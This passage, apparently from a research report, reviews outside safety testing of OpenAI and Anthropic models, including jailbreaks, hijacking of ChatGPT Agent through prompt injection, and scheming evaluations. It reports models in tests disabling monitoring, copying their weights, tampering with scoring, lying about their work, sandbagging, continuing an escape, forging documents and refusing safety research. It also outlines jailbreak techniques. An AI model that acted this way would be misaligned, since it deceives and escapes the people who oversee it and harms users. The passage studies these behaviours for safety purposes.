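| 19 red-teamers with biology doctorates | About 380 hours | 46 possible jailbreaks, 3 of which gave specific, usable information | No fix reported; the monitor would have blocked all 3 |
| FAR.AI | 80 hours | Several partial vulnerabilities, and a possible attack on the whole system that made the answers much worse | Some fixes, left until after launch |
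| Participants on a platform run by Gray Swan, a security company | 28,367 attempts | 277 successful jailbreak reports, of 6 distinct types | No fix reported; the monitor would have blocked 58 of 60 examples, and the other 2 were grading errors |

OpenAI thus counted many attacks that succeeded against the model as failures against the complete system. That is a fair way to judge layered safeguards, but it relies heavily on the monitor, and UK AISI had just found a jailbreak that defeated the monitor and all the other safeguards.

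Several outside cybersecurity organisations also tested ChatGPT Agent for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or other material that an AI system will read. OpenAI writes that red-teaming informed its defences throughout development, but it withholds the attacks and the fixes to avoid helping future attackers. That reason is sensible, but it means outsiders can't check any specific fix.

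OpenAI was a little more open about GPT-5. In two weeks, two outside groups reported 47 prompt-injection findings, which yielded ten notable issues. Before release, OpenAI changed its safeguard logic and how ChatGPT handles connectors, its links to outside services such as email. It planned more work on other risks. The order of events is clear here, though OpenAI does not match individual findings to repairs.

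### The takeover of ChatGPT Agent

CAISI's best-documented finding concerned the security of ChatGPT Agent's users. Early access to the product helped CAISI's staff understand how it was built. They then attacked the version that OpenAI had released, so the resulting fix came after the product was already in use.

CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in the ordinary software around the model. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where they were logged in.

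The flaws at first seemed unexploitable because of other protections. CAISI then combined them with agent hijacking, which uses prompt injection to make an agent follow an attacker's instructions. The complete attack worked about half the time. CAISI's staff used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws. OpenAI says CAISI initially thought the flaws were unexploitable, whereas CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes that belief to OpenAI's engineers. OpenAI's version is probably more reliable, since CyberScoop was summarising the company's post.

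OpenAI already knew that the model was vulnerable to hijacking. In OpenAI's tests before launch, the model alone resisted only 67% of simulated attempts to make it fetch and leak sensitive data, so other safeguards had to stop the rest. CAISI showed that an attacker could also get past those safeguards by combining hijacking with conventional software flaws.

OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report. OpenAI dates this work to July, so if CAISI found the flaws that month, users had the vulnerable version for about two weeks at most. The speed is plausible because blocking one step is enough to stop an attack that depends on several. But OpenAI doesn't describe the fix or report that CAISI retried the attack. A narrow fix could have stopped this attack while leaving the model just as easy to hijack by other means.

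### Anthropic's classifiers

The two institutes also tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the main protection against weapons-related misuse of Claude Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1. Anthropic first writes a "constitution" that divides uses of its models into forbidden, sensitive but possibly acceptable, and clearly acceptable ones. It then generates artificial conversations of each kind and trains the classifiers to tell them apart. When Opus 4 launched in May 2025, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

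In the September post, Anthropic lists five types of finding from the government testers.

| What the testers found | What Anthropic did |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt injections that got past early classifiers | Patched them |
| A sophisticated universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges | Restructured the safeguards |
| Requests disguised with ciphers and substituted characters | Improved detection |
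| Universal jailbreaks that broke harmful text into innocent-looking pieces | Made targeted improvements to its filters |
| An automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was still using the finding to improve safeguards in September |

Anthropic writes that the testers found vulnerabilities both before and after deployment but doesn't date each one. The prompt injections affected early classifiers, so they may well have come before the launch of Opus 4. The automated attack was still recent in September, so it almost certainly came after the launch. The other three could have come before or after. The institutes tested classifiers before deployment, but the post doesn't show which repairs were ready for which launch.

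Anthropic estimated in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published with Opus 4, that it could often adjust a classifier in one to ten days but would need weeks or months for a new architecture. If the testers found the encoded jailbreak shortly before a launch, the redesign would have come too late for that model.

Anthropic can quickly patch a reported jailbreak by having a language model write many variations of it and retraining the classifier on them. It tested this method in its own trial, separate from the patches it made for the institutes, using about 16,000 red-team prompts divided by date. Training on variations of the older attacks cut the success rate of the newer ones from 11% to 0.53%. But the classifier also wrongly blocked 21.5% of the harmless questions in an advanced biology set, up from 17.9%, so a patch can work well against jailbreaks and still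 make a model less useful to biologists.

The September post doesn't describe the new architecture, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Anthropic system that addresses very similar weaknesses. The older system used separate classifiers for the request and the answer, and each checked only its own half of the exchange. An attacker could scatter a request across a longer text or have the model disguise its answer so that the answer looked harmless by itself. The replacement, an "exchange classifier", checks the answer together with the request. Later versions add a first check that uses signals from inside the model and needs little compute, and they send only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more.

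The exchange classifier may be the redesign that Anthropic credited to the government testers, or a continuation of it. But Cunningham and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, say they found the weaknesses through their own further testing. They thank UK AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI for red-teaming "various versions" of the system but don't link any of the three organizations to a particular change.

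Anthropic's paid red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in about 695,000 attempts on the older system and one in about 198,000 attempts on the final version. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if it let an attacker get detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. With so few vulnerabilities, the difference could be due to chance. If the two systems were equally vulnerable and every attempt were independent, a result at least this favourable to the final version would occur about 15% of the time.

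The final version of the classifiers cost roughly a thirtieth as much to run as the older system, and it would have refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.073%. Developers have less reason to loosen a safeguard that is cheap to run and rarely blocks legitimate users. However, Cunningham and colleagues report that expert red-teamers outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

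### A classifier for nuclear weapons questions

Another part of the US government helped Anthropic build a new safeguard. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, began assessing Claude models in April 2024 and red-teamed them in a secure environment for a year. Anthropic announced the resulting classifier on 21 August 2025, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported.

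A private company can't easily write such a test alone, because much of the knowledge needed to recognise a dangerous question is secret. NNSA used its red-teaming to compile a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that separates worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic tested the classifier on artificial conversations to avoid showing the government those of real users. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

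In a preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons-related prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, there were more than 300 prompts in total, so perhaps 80 were harmless. With no false alarms in 80 cases, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%. As with GPT-4o's voice classifier, even a 1% rate could mean many more false alarms than correct ones in ordinary use.

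The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic ran it on a share of Claude's traffic. When nuclear weapons and the Middle East were in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing events. A second system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous test prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is a useful check because the red-teamers could not have adapted their prompts to the classifier, but Anthropic does not say how many prompts it caught or missed.

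The classifier is one of the clearest cases of outside testing leading to a new safeguard. However, Anthropic described it as experimental, added it to a service already in use, and did not hold back or change a model launch because of it.

### Confirmation and retesting

The institutes have confirmed less than the companies have published. UK AISI confirms in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it worked with both companies and had access to non-public tools and details of their safeguards, but it refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings and fixes. NIST credits the work with concrete improvements in its notice and also refers readers to the posts.

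Both institutes directed readers to the companies' posts, which gives the posts some support. The institutes would have had good reason to object if a company had invented a finding or badly misdescribed one. But they depend on the companies for access, which may discourage them from disagreeing publicly over smaller points, such as how complete a fix was.

| Case | Found before release? | Specific account of the change? | Confirmed by the tester? | Retested? |
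| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven universal attacks on ChatGPT Agent | Yes | Gives the number of attacks but not the individual repairs | In general terms | UK AISI kept testing the system; no published result for these seven |
| Jailbreak that beat all of GPT-5's layers | Yes, but not yet patched at launch | No | In general terms | None reported |
| Takeover of ChatGPT Agent | No | Describes the flaws and the speed of the fix, but not the fix | In general terms | None reported |
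| Anthropic's classifiers | Some before, some after | Describes types of attack and only broad types of repair | In general terms | The institutes tested later versions; no published result for each fix |
| Nuclear classifier | No | Yes, with test figures | Anthropic reports that NNSA checked the results | NNSA reviewed repeated tests that Anthropic ran |

The work with UK AISI comes closest to a proper retest, because the same outside testers tried successively stronger versions and could adapt their attacks each time. But neither company has published a list of UK AISI's attacks with success rates before and after the fixes.

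UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, released in December 2025, draws on two years of testing. According to the UK government, the time UK AISI's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. In a talk that month, *State of Jailbreaks*, UK AISI's Xander Davies (2025) gave what appears to be the same comparison, a rise from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. Every system that UK AISI had tested remained vulnerable.

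This is stronger evidence of progress than the companies' lists of repairs, because the testers measured the improvement themselves on complete systems. It doesn't show how much their reports contributed. Davies attributes the improvement to companies' deliberate investment in protecting against certain kinds of misuse, and that investment also included in-house work and many other outside testers. The gains varied by company and by type of misuse. The latest models from some companies took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, and those from others took about five hours. UK AISI needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse, but only about ten minutes to get other harmful content.

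## What happened when outside testers found deceptive or cheating models?

A classifier can recognise a request about growing a dangerous virus from its text, but a lie is harder to catch. A model's false report that it finished a job looks just like a true one, so a filter would need information about what actually happened. Developers can monitor a model's reasoning and actions for signs of deception, but they usually have to retrain the model to remove the behaviour.

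Outside testers found deception or cheating in several leading models from late 2024 onwards. Anthropic retrained one of them, Claude Opus 4, before release, but says it had already seen most of what the testers reported. The developers of the other models published the findings but did not report fixing the problems.

### Scheming in o1, cheating in o3

Apollo Research tests for scheming by giving a model a goal inside a fictional company and letting it discover a reason to deceive the people in charge, such as a plan to replace the model. In some runs, Apollo also tells the model to achieve the goal because nothing else matters. This instruction, which Apollo's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* calls a strong goal nudge, makes a large difference to the results.

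Apollo ran these tests on o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. When o1 had reason to think it was being monitored and would be shut down for pursuing its goal, it tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of runs. When it found memos about its replacement, it tried to overwrite the new model with its own weights (the numbers that make up a model) in 2% of runs. Transformer's *OpenAI's new model tried to avoid being shut down* reported both figures and noted that they came from runs in which o1 was told to pursue its goal at all costs. Without that instruction, o1 tried to disable the monitoring in 0.3% of runs, according to *Models Can Use Tools in Deceptive Ways*. Futurism reported that o1 kept denying what it had done in 99% of cases when testers questioned it, a figure that covers only the few runs in which it had already misbehaved.

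OpenAI published Apollo's results when it released o1, but no resulting change to the model has come to light. The effect on research is easier to see, though any benefit would have gone to later models. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (September 2025) presented an early method for reducing scheming and new tests that the company had developed with Apollo.

The system card for o3 and o4-mini, dated 16 April 2025, summarises METR's 15-day evaluation of earlier versions of the two models (OpenAI, 2025). METR detected cheating by o3 in roughly 1% of all task attempts, but the rate varied by task. When the task was to make a piece of code run faster on a graphics chip, o3 tampered with the scoring instead in 5 of 24 runs, for example by altering the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short time. With only 24 runs, the true rate on that task could be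 anywhere from about 7% to 42% (95% confidence interval).

METR counted o3's successful cheats as failures, so cheating did not inflate its estimate of the model's abilities. It saw no sign that o3 was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in a test), but warned that sandbagging might not be visible in the model's answers. It did not think o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk.

Apollo also tested o3 and o4-mini, and both schemed less than o1. But in one scenario, a model was given 100 computing credits, too few for an urgent job, and told not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original amount. OpenAI says everyday users should be aware of such discrepancies between what the models say and what they do, but it reports no retraining in response to either tester's findings.

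### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 before the launch in May 2025, hoping to reduce the blind spots in its own assessment. Apollo used much the same methods it had used on o1. It found the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied, though it had not yet tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The snapshot was more proactive than earlier models when it schemed, and it sometimes kept up the deception under questioning. It could also sandbag when a good score would have led to its withdrawal.

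In the most extreme run, the model tried to keep an animal welfare policy in force at a fictional farming company. It wrote a "legally binding" commitment with fake signatures, drafted a press release, hid copies of a model file and wrote scripts meant to restore the policy if someone removed it. The plan would probably have failed even in the simulation, partly because the model had misconfigured a scheduled task. Apollo saw weaker forms of this behaviour in several other runs, including a few without the nudge.

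Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe when it schemed. But it schemed at such high rates that Apollo wrote "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally". Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) made clear that the advice concerned an early version, but Apollo says people still sometimes misunderstood it.

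In the Opus 4 system card, Anthropic replies that the findings largely matched what its own staff had seen in the same snapshot. It calls the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7, its previous model, highly concerning. It also objects that the scenarios were artificial and that most told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". It believes the main cause was that the snapshot obeyed harmful system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model at the start of a conversation).

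That obedience was the most serious problem in Anthropic's own tests. In one test, the system prompt told the model to run a medical advice app that sold sham products, and early snapshots complied in almost every case. Anthropic's staff found that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. They do not think this was the only cause, and they made several other changes to the training besides restoring the dataset, all of which were needed. The final model complied at the much lower rate seen in earlier Claude models.

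When Anthropic published the card, it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. Based on its own tests in similar scenarios, Anthropic judged that the model now behaved roughly like other models already in use.

### Apollo's later retest

After the launch, Apollo ran its tests on the released model and, with Anthropic's permission, published a comparison with the early snapshot. This was a true retest, but it came too late to affect the release.

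| Setting, across seven tasks | Tasks with less scheming | Tasks with more scheming | Overall change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the nudge | 5 | 1 | Rate roughly halved |
| With the strong nudge | 4 | 3 | No significant change |

The halving is probably not due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals for the two versions do not overlap. But without the nudge, the released model schemed more often than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models that Apollo Research tested, so Anthropic's judgment at launch was somewhat optimistic, at least by comparison with its own models.

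The pattern also fits poorly with Anthropic's explanation that obedience to system prompts caused most of the scheming. If it had, fixing that fault should have helped most when the prompt pushed the model hardest, but Apollo found the improvement only where the prompt pushed less. One possible reason is that Anthropic trained the model to resist openly harmful instructions, whereas goals in Apollo's tests, such as promoting renewable energy, can be harmless in themselves. A model could learn to refuse to help with the sham medical app and still deceive people to promote solar power.

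Apollo is unsure whether its advice was right. It did not know how Anthropic had trained the snapshot or what safeguards the company planned, and had difficulty extrapolating from simple simulations to real use. Its tests also don't separate a model's ability to scheme from its inclination to do so, which makes a high score hard to interpret. Apollo now thinks it should have warned that everyday users would probably encounter deception, and should have recommended that Anthropic investigate the cause and do more safety training before deployment.

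Anthropic says it investigated and retrained the model before the public release. The advice also covered internal use, but Anthropic did not mention in its reply to Apollo whether staff kept using the tested snapshot.

### Would Anthropic have fixed it anyway?

Outside testing may have worked here. Apollo issued its warning before launch, Anthropic did not release that snapshot, and the version it did release schemed less in one of the two settings. But developers don't ordinarily release early snapshots unchanged, so not releasing this one is weak evidence that the warning had an effect.

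Anthropic's account supports the opposite reading. Its staff had already seen most of the behaviour, and they found the missing dataset while investigating a problem from their own tests. A model that would help sell fake medicine whenever instructed to in a system prompt was dangerous and commercially embarrassing, so Anthropic had good reason to fix the fault without Apollo.

Other in-house findings led to retraining. An early snapshot sometimes acted as though it belonged to a fictional company from one of Anthropic's published experiments, because about 150,000 transcripts from that research had ended up in its training data. Anthropic trained the model on better answers to the same prompts, which largely eliminated the problem.

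However, a company may not fix a fault it has found. Anthropic found that once Opus 4 believed it had escaped from the company's servers, it would generally carry on with the escape. The company added training against this only very late, and the behaviour was still largely present in the released model. Anthropic accepted the risk because it thought its security was good enough to prevent a real escape. An outside warning could plausibly affect which faults a company treats as urgent, even when its staff know about all of them.

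The order of events would help settle the question, but the system card gives no dates for Apollo's report, Anthropic's first observations or the restoration of the dataset. On the available evidence, Anthropic would probably have corrected the main fault without Apollo's report. Neither party attributes the retraining to Apollo, so it is not a credited change. Apollo's later comparison is a more certain contribution, because it gave the public an independent measurement of how much the repair had fixed.

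### A refusal problem that UK AISI found

UK AISI has focused on whether a model would sabotage AI safety research if a company used it as a research assistant. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 and three released models. A second AI model plays the users and simulates the computer system, in an imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The scenarios vary in the research's purpose, the task, whether the work would change the tested model, and whether a person is involved.

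An automated grader flagged some runs as possible sabotage. The institute's staff read a sample of these and found only false alarms. But they also found that Opus 4.5 and an older model, Sonnet 4.5, often refused to help. The models objected, for example, to research that would reduce a model's autonomy or contribute directly to their own training. A refusal is at least visible to the user, but it could become a serious obstacle if companies want models to do much of their safety research.

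UK AISI then spent three working days testing an early snapshot of the next model, Opus 4.6. It again found no sabotage, and the refusals had fallen sharply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 gives the institute's figures.

| UK AISI's measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses safety research tasks | 62% | 60% | 26% |
| Mentions that it may be in a test | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
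| Picks out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

This is the best example in the 2026 system cards of an outside alignment finding followed by an improvement. Anthropic credits UK AISI's earlier audit with revealing this type of refusal. Anthropic then built a narrower evaluation of the problem, which also showed a large improvement, and UK AISI checked the new model before release. The institute later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final version, which removes the usual doubt about whether testers and customers had the same model.

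The cause of the improvement is less certain. Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall rate of unnecessary refusals among the Claude models Anthropic compared, so more general training could partly explain the drop in refusals of safety research. The model still refused safety research more often than the same tasks with ordinary research aims. The improvement also came one model late, since Opus 4.5 still refused 60% of the time in the comparison.

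### Other findings from 2026

Andon Labs, which tests models by having them run a simulated vending machine business, found that Opus 4.6 was highly motivated to win and behaved worse than its predecessors. It arranged prices with competitors, lied to suppliers about exclusivity and told a customer that a refund was coming when it had not sent one. The model had been told that it would be judged solely on its bank balance. As with o3, the published response was a caution to users, with Anthropic advising developers to be more careful with such instructions than they had been with earlier models.

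Apollo tested GPT-5.5 before OpenAI released it in April 2026. When given an impossible programming task, the model lied about having completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) does not give the number of samples, so it is hard to judge how precise these rates are. Apollo saw no deception on its other tests of covert action and did not find a substantially higher risk of catastrophe than with earlier models.

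OpenAI attributes no change to Apollo's finding. The tested snapshot was representative of the final model, so the result probably applied to the model customers received. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the next family of models went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, although still rarely. This is a different fault from lying about finished work, so it does not show whether the newer models lie less.

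METR's tests that year found less for Anthropic to fix. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the public and restricted versions of the same model. It concludes that the model remained well below the level of Anthropic's engineers in AI research and development, and describes METR's tests as consistent with this conclusion. Anthropic reported similar agreement for Fable 5.1. METR also reviews companies' risk reports, and its criticism can lead a company to revise the report instead of retraining the model.

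### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness weakens all of these results, because a developer sees nothing to fix if the model behaves well only during tests. A model that suspects a test could also look worse than it is if it plays along with a scenario it thinks is fictional.

In 2025, models recognizing that they were being tested seemed a fairly small problem. When Apollo tested Opus 4 and other models of that generation, a rough check found that models noticed the test and acted on it in fewer than 1% of cases. Anthropic's own check found possible signs of awareness in 5 of 414 conversations with the final Opus 4. Apollo still had to repair its scenarios, because models had begun to notice impossible dates and files far too small to contain an AI model.

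By April 2026, 22.1% of Apollo's samples from GPT-5.5 contained at least moderate signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested. Counting methods differ, so the exact increase is unknown, but Apollo measured a rise on a single scale from 11.7% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.3 Codex to 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4 and 22.1% for GPT-5.5.

In one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, GPT-5.5 had an incentive to score below 50% but answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. It was the first OpenAI model Apollo had tested that never sandbagged on this group of tasks. However, it showed at least moderate signs of suspecting a test in 52% of the samples with the incentive and in none of the samples without it. It is unclear whether the model was honest or answered correctly because it recognised an honesty test.

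How often a model mentions tests is a poor guide to whether it recognises them. UK AISI found that Opus 4.6 mentioned tests much less than its predecessors but was better at identifying them. Anthropic similarly concluded from its own work that the model was good at telling tests from real use but did not consistently reveal that it had done so. A drop in mentions could therefore be a bad sign, because it gives testers less warning that a result is unreliable.

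Testers can make their simulations more realistic. Souly and colleagues studied the requests that Claude Code sends and copied its tools and working patterns. On ordinary programming tasks, models then struggled to tell the imitation from the institute's real use of Claude Code. The most accurate model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models still found the sabotage scenarios easier to recognise as simulations, because the tasks themselves were suspicious. Souly and colleagues argue that this may matter less than it seems to, because if real tasks of the same kind would arouse the same suspicion, a model's behaviour in the test is still a reasonable guide to its behaviour in real use. That depends on companies giving models such tasks, and the institute thinks they probably do not yet do so for many of the riskiest ones.

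Apollo received an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo expected to learn little without substantial further experiments. Those would have taken a significant amount of time, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. In its agreed statement in the system card, Apollo says the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

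Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early February. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical essay on the system card, argues that Anthropic treated the failed test as a minor procedural matter when it should have been alarmed. That is a little unfair about disclosure, because Anthropic gave the result its own section and let Apollo help write it. Anthropic also suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test and checked whether its behaviour changed, but these in-house experiments could not replace the independent assessment that Apollo had been unable to make. The alignment assessment in the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has sections on outside tests by UK AISI and Andon Labs, but none on tests by Apollo.

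## Have outside reviewers changed system cards and risk reports?

Some outside reviewers examine the developer's argument that a model is safe without testing the model themselves. They ask whether the developer's experiments could have revealed a danger and whether the results support the conclusion. In response to their criticism, the developer may run a better experiment or correct a document. The public can check for such changes if the reviewer or the developer publishes what the reviewer asked for.

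### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI postponed the launch of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, then released both on 5 August 2025 as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain. OpenAI can't patch or withdraw such a model once people have copies, so it has to judge the risk correctly before release.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous gpt-oss could become if an attacker modified it. OpenAI staff trained away the model's refusals, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The resulting model scored below OpenAI's o3 on nearly all the company's own tests, and OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High"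 danger threshold. This result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They received a draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from a trial run on another model, and had a one-hour question session with the researchers. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers made 22 recommendations, and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers labelled high-urgency.

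METR (2025) published its own account in October. It had made 17 recommendations, and its table shows how many OpenAI implemented.

| Subject of METR's recommendations | Made | Implemented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drawing out the model's full abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

The most useful changes concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find and fix errors in laboratory procedures. METR paid special attention to it because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. If flaws in the test or weak training had lowered the models' scores, OpenAI could have underestimated the danger. METR asked for checks on the test and for training data that resembled it more closely.

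OpenAI did both. It corrected a version of the test that had overstated performance and reran all the models. It also had o3 insert errors into existing procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them. OpenAI then added a new test based on 52 procedures that were not available online. The retrained model still fell short of the experts on both tests. The advice made the experiment more demanding but did not change OpenAI's conclusion.

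OpenAI explains its decision on each of the three high-urgency recommendations it declined:

- **Take the best of several attempts in every test.** OpenAI had done this in some experiments and expected little gain from repeating it everywhere.
- **Drop ProtocolQA from the danger thresholds, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly.** OpenAI replied that the test provided a safety signal that no other test did, and that wider changes to its criteria were outside the scope of this release.
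- **Estimate how much an open model would help where closed models refuse.** OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions in its tests, so the comparison would show little.

The recommendation about ProtocolQA was probably the one most likely to affect the verdict. Without that test, o3 would have beaten the expert baseline on all three remaining tests, and placing it below the threshold would have been harder to defend. OpenAI's reply is still reasonable, since o3 also fell short of experts on the new test. The card doesn't explain why OpenAI refused the other eight recommendations, although OpenAI did tell METR why it declined METR's.

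### The value of a denominator

Developers often write that they made changes in response to outside feedback, which would be true even if they adopted one suggestion out of fifty. OpenAI published the total number of suggestions it received, so readers could see how much advice it turned down. Such disclosure is rare, and OpenAI gave no similar breakdown for the 16 most serious biology submissions on ChatGPT Agent.

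OpenAI adopted 75% of the high-urgency recommendations but only 2 of the other 10. It also seems to have preferred to improve experiments it was already running rather than add new ones.

However, counting recommendations gives a clearer sentence the same weight as a new experiment, and OpenAI had limited the recommendations in advance. They had to be achievable within 14 business days and concern the tests, though an earlier version of the guidelines had also allowed recommendations about safeguards. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. OpenAI therefore adopted half of a list that already excluded the recommendations that would have taken the most work.

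The two published accounts also disagree about how many of METR's 17 recommendations OpenAI adopted. METR writes that OpenAI claimed 9, but METR's own table lists 8. The difference is probably METR's request for clear criteria for rating a model High. In the card, OpenAI lists this as implemented and writes that it "clarified the preparedness criteria". METR counts it as only partly addressed, because OpenAI added a description of a "holistic process" but published no criteria. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not reveal them, so outsiders still have no standard they can check.

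The counts of high-urgency recommendations don't match either. METR labelled 6 of its 17 recommendations high-urgency, and the other reviewers account for only 5 of the 22, so there should be at most 11. OpenAI counts 12, perhaps because it merged overlapping recommendations that reviewers had labelled differently.

The gpt-oss review does well on the four questions for credited changes. The advice came before release, OpenAI described specific changes, and METR read the published paper and confirmed most of them. But the changes were to the study and the documents, and neither OpenAI nor METR reports that the review altered the released model.

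A nondisclosure agreement also limited what METR could publish. METR had originally described how the published paper differed from an earlier draft on thresholds. OpenAI asked it to remove the passage because the company treats drafts as confidential. METR says the edit did not affect its conclusions, but it left readers without a direct comparison of the two versions on thresholds, which are still in dispute.

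### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has let METR publish more about its disagreements. In 2025 Anthropic began writing reports on sabotage risk, which is the danger that a model acting on its own will contribute to a later catastrophe. The model might, for instance, undermine safety research or corrupt the training data of future models. METR received unredacted drafts, questioned staff and listed its objections. It called an objection significant if the objection cast real doubt on a claim without overturning the report's main conclusion.

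| Anthropic document | Issues METR first raised | Issues left after revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | 6 significant, 17 minor | 3 significant, 9 minor |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 (2026) | 8 significant, 15 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor |
| Section on automated research (2026) | 5 significant, 4 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor |

The pilot totals are METR's own. The 2026 totals count the items on METR's lists, excluding any that were fully resolved in private correspondence. The last row assumes revisions that METR expected Anthropic to make.

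#### A correction in the pilot report

The pilot review produced the most important correction. Developers often look for deception in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If training penalises the model for writing about bad intentions, it may learn not to mention them, and their absence from the reasoning is then weak evidence that the model's intentions are good.

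METR asked Anthropic whether it had put such pressure on Opus 4. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. Anthropic revised parts of the report and later published information about the problem in another model's system card.

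This was a real concession because Anthropic withdrew a favourable factual claim that METR could not have disproved alone, and the new facts weakened part of Anthropic's safety argument. Anthropic (2025) also acknowledges making edits in response to the reviews, so this counts as a credited change.

METR still had three significant objections. It thought the model might hide bad goals without reasoning about them in writing, and that Anthropic underestimated how much evaluation awareness could distort its tests. It also could not tell how Anthropic had judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage. METR nevertheless agreed that the overall risk was very low.

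METR also had to trust much of the information Anthropic provided. To check for misrepresentation, it asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

#### Two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report

For Opus 4.6, METR reviewed both the original report and the revised one, checking whether the new text answered its objections. This is the closest equivalent to a retest for a document. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists the two significant and six minor issues that METR dropped after the revision.

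Anthropic had argued mainly that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, was unlikely to produce dangerous goals. In one of the dropped objections, METR pointed out that such goals could also arise in earlier training on text or examples. After the revision, METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on Anthropic's claim that its training was unlikely to produce them.

METR remained "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests, and still had two major objections. The first was that the model might recognise the tests, and that Anthropic's assessment had already missed some milder misbehaviour. The second was that Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do.

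For that limit, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But five had initially answered differently, and two of them thought the model could already do so. Anthropic contacted the five and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model's abilities. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

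METR learned privately of methodological problems in another of Anthropic's experiments, which measured how well the model could secretly complete harmful side tasks. Anthropic left these problems out of its report, but METR disclosed them in its review. The published scores probably overstated the model's skill, so METR was slightly less worried about this skill but more inclined to suspect undetected faults in the other experiments.

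#### The survey and the automated-research review

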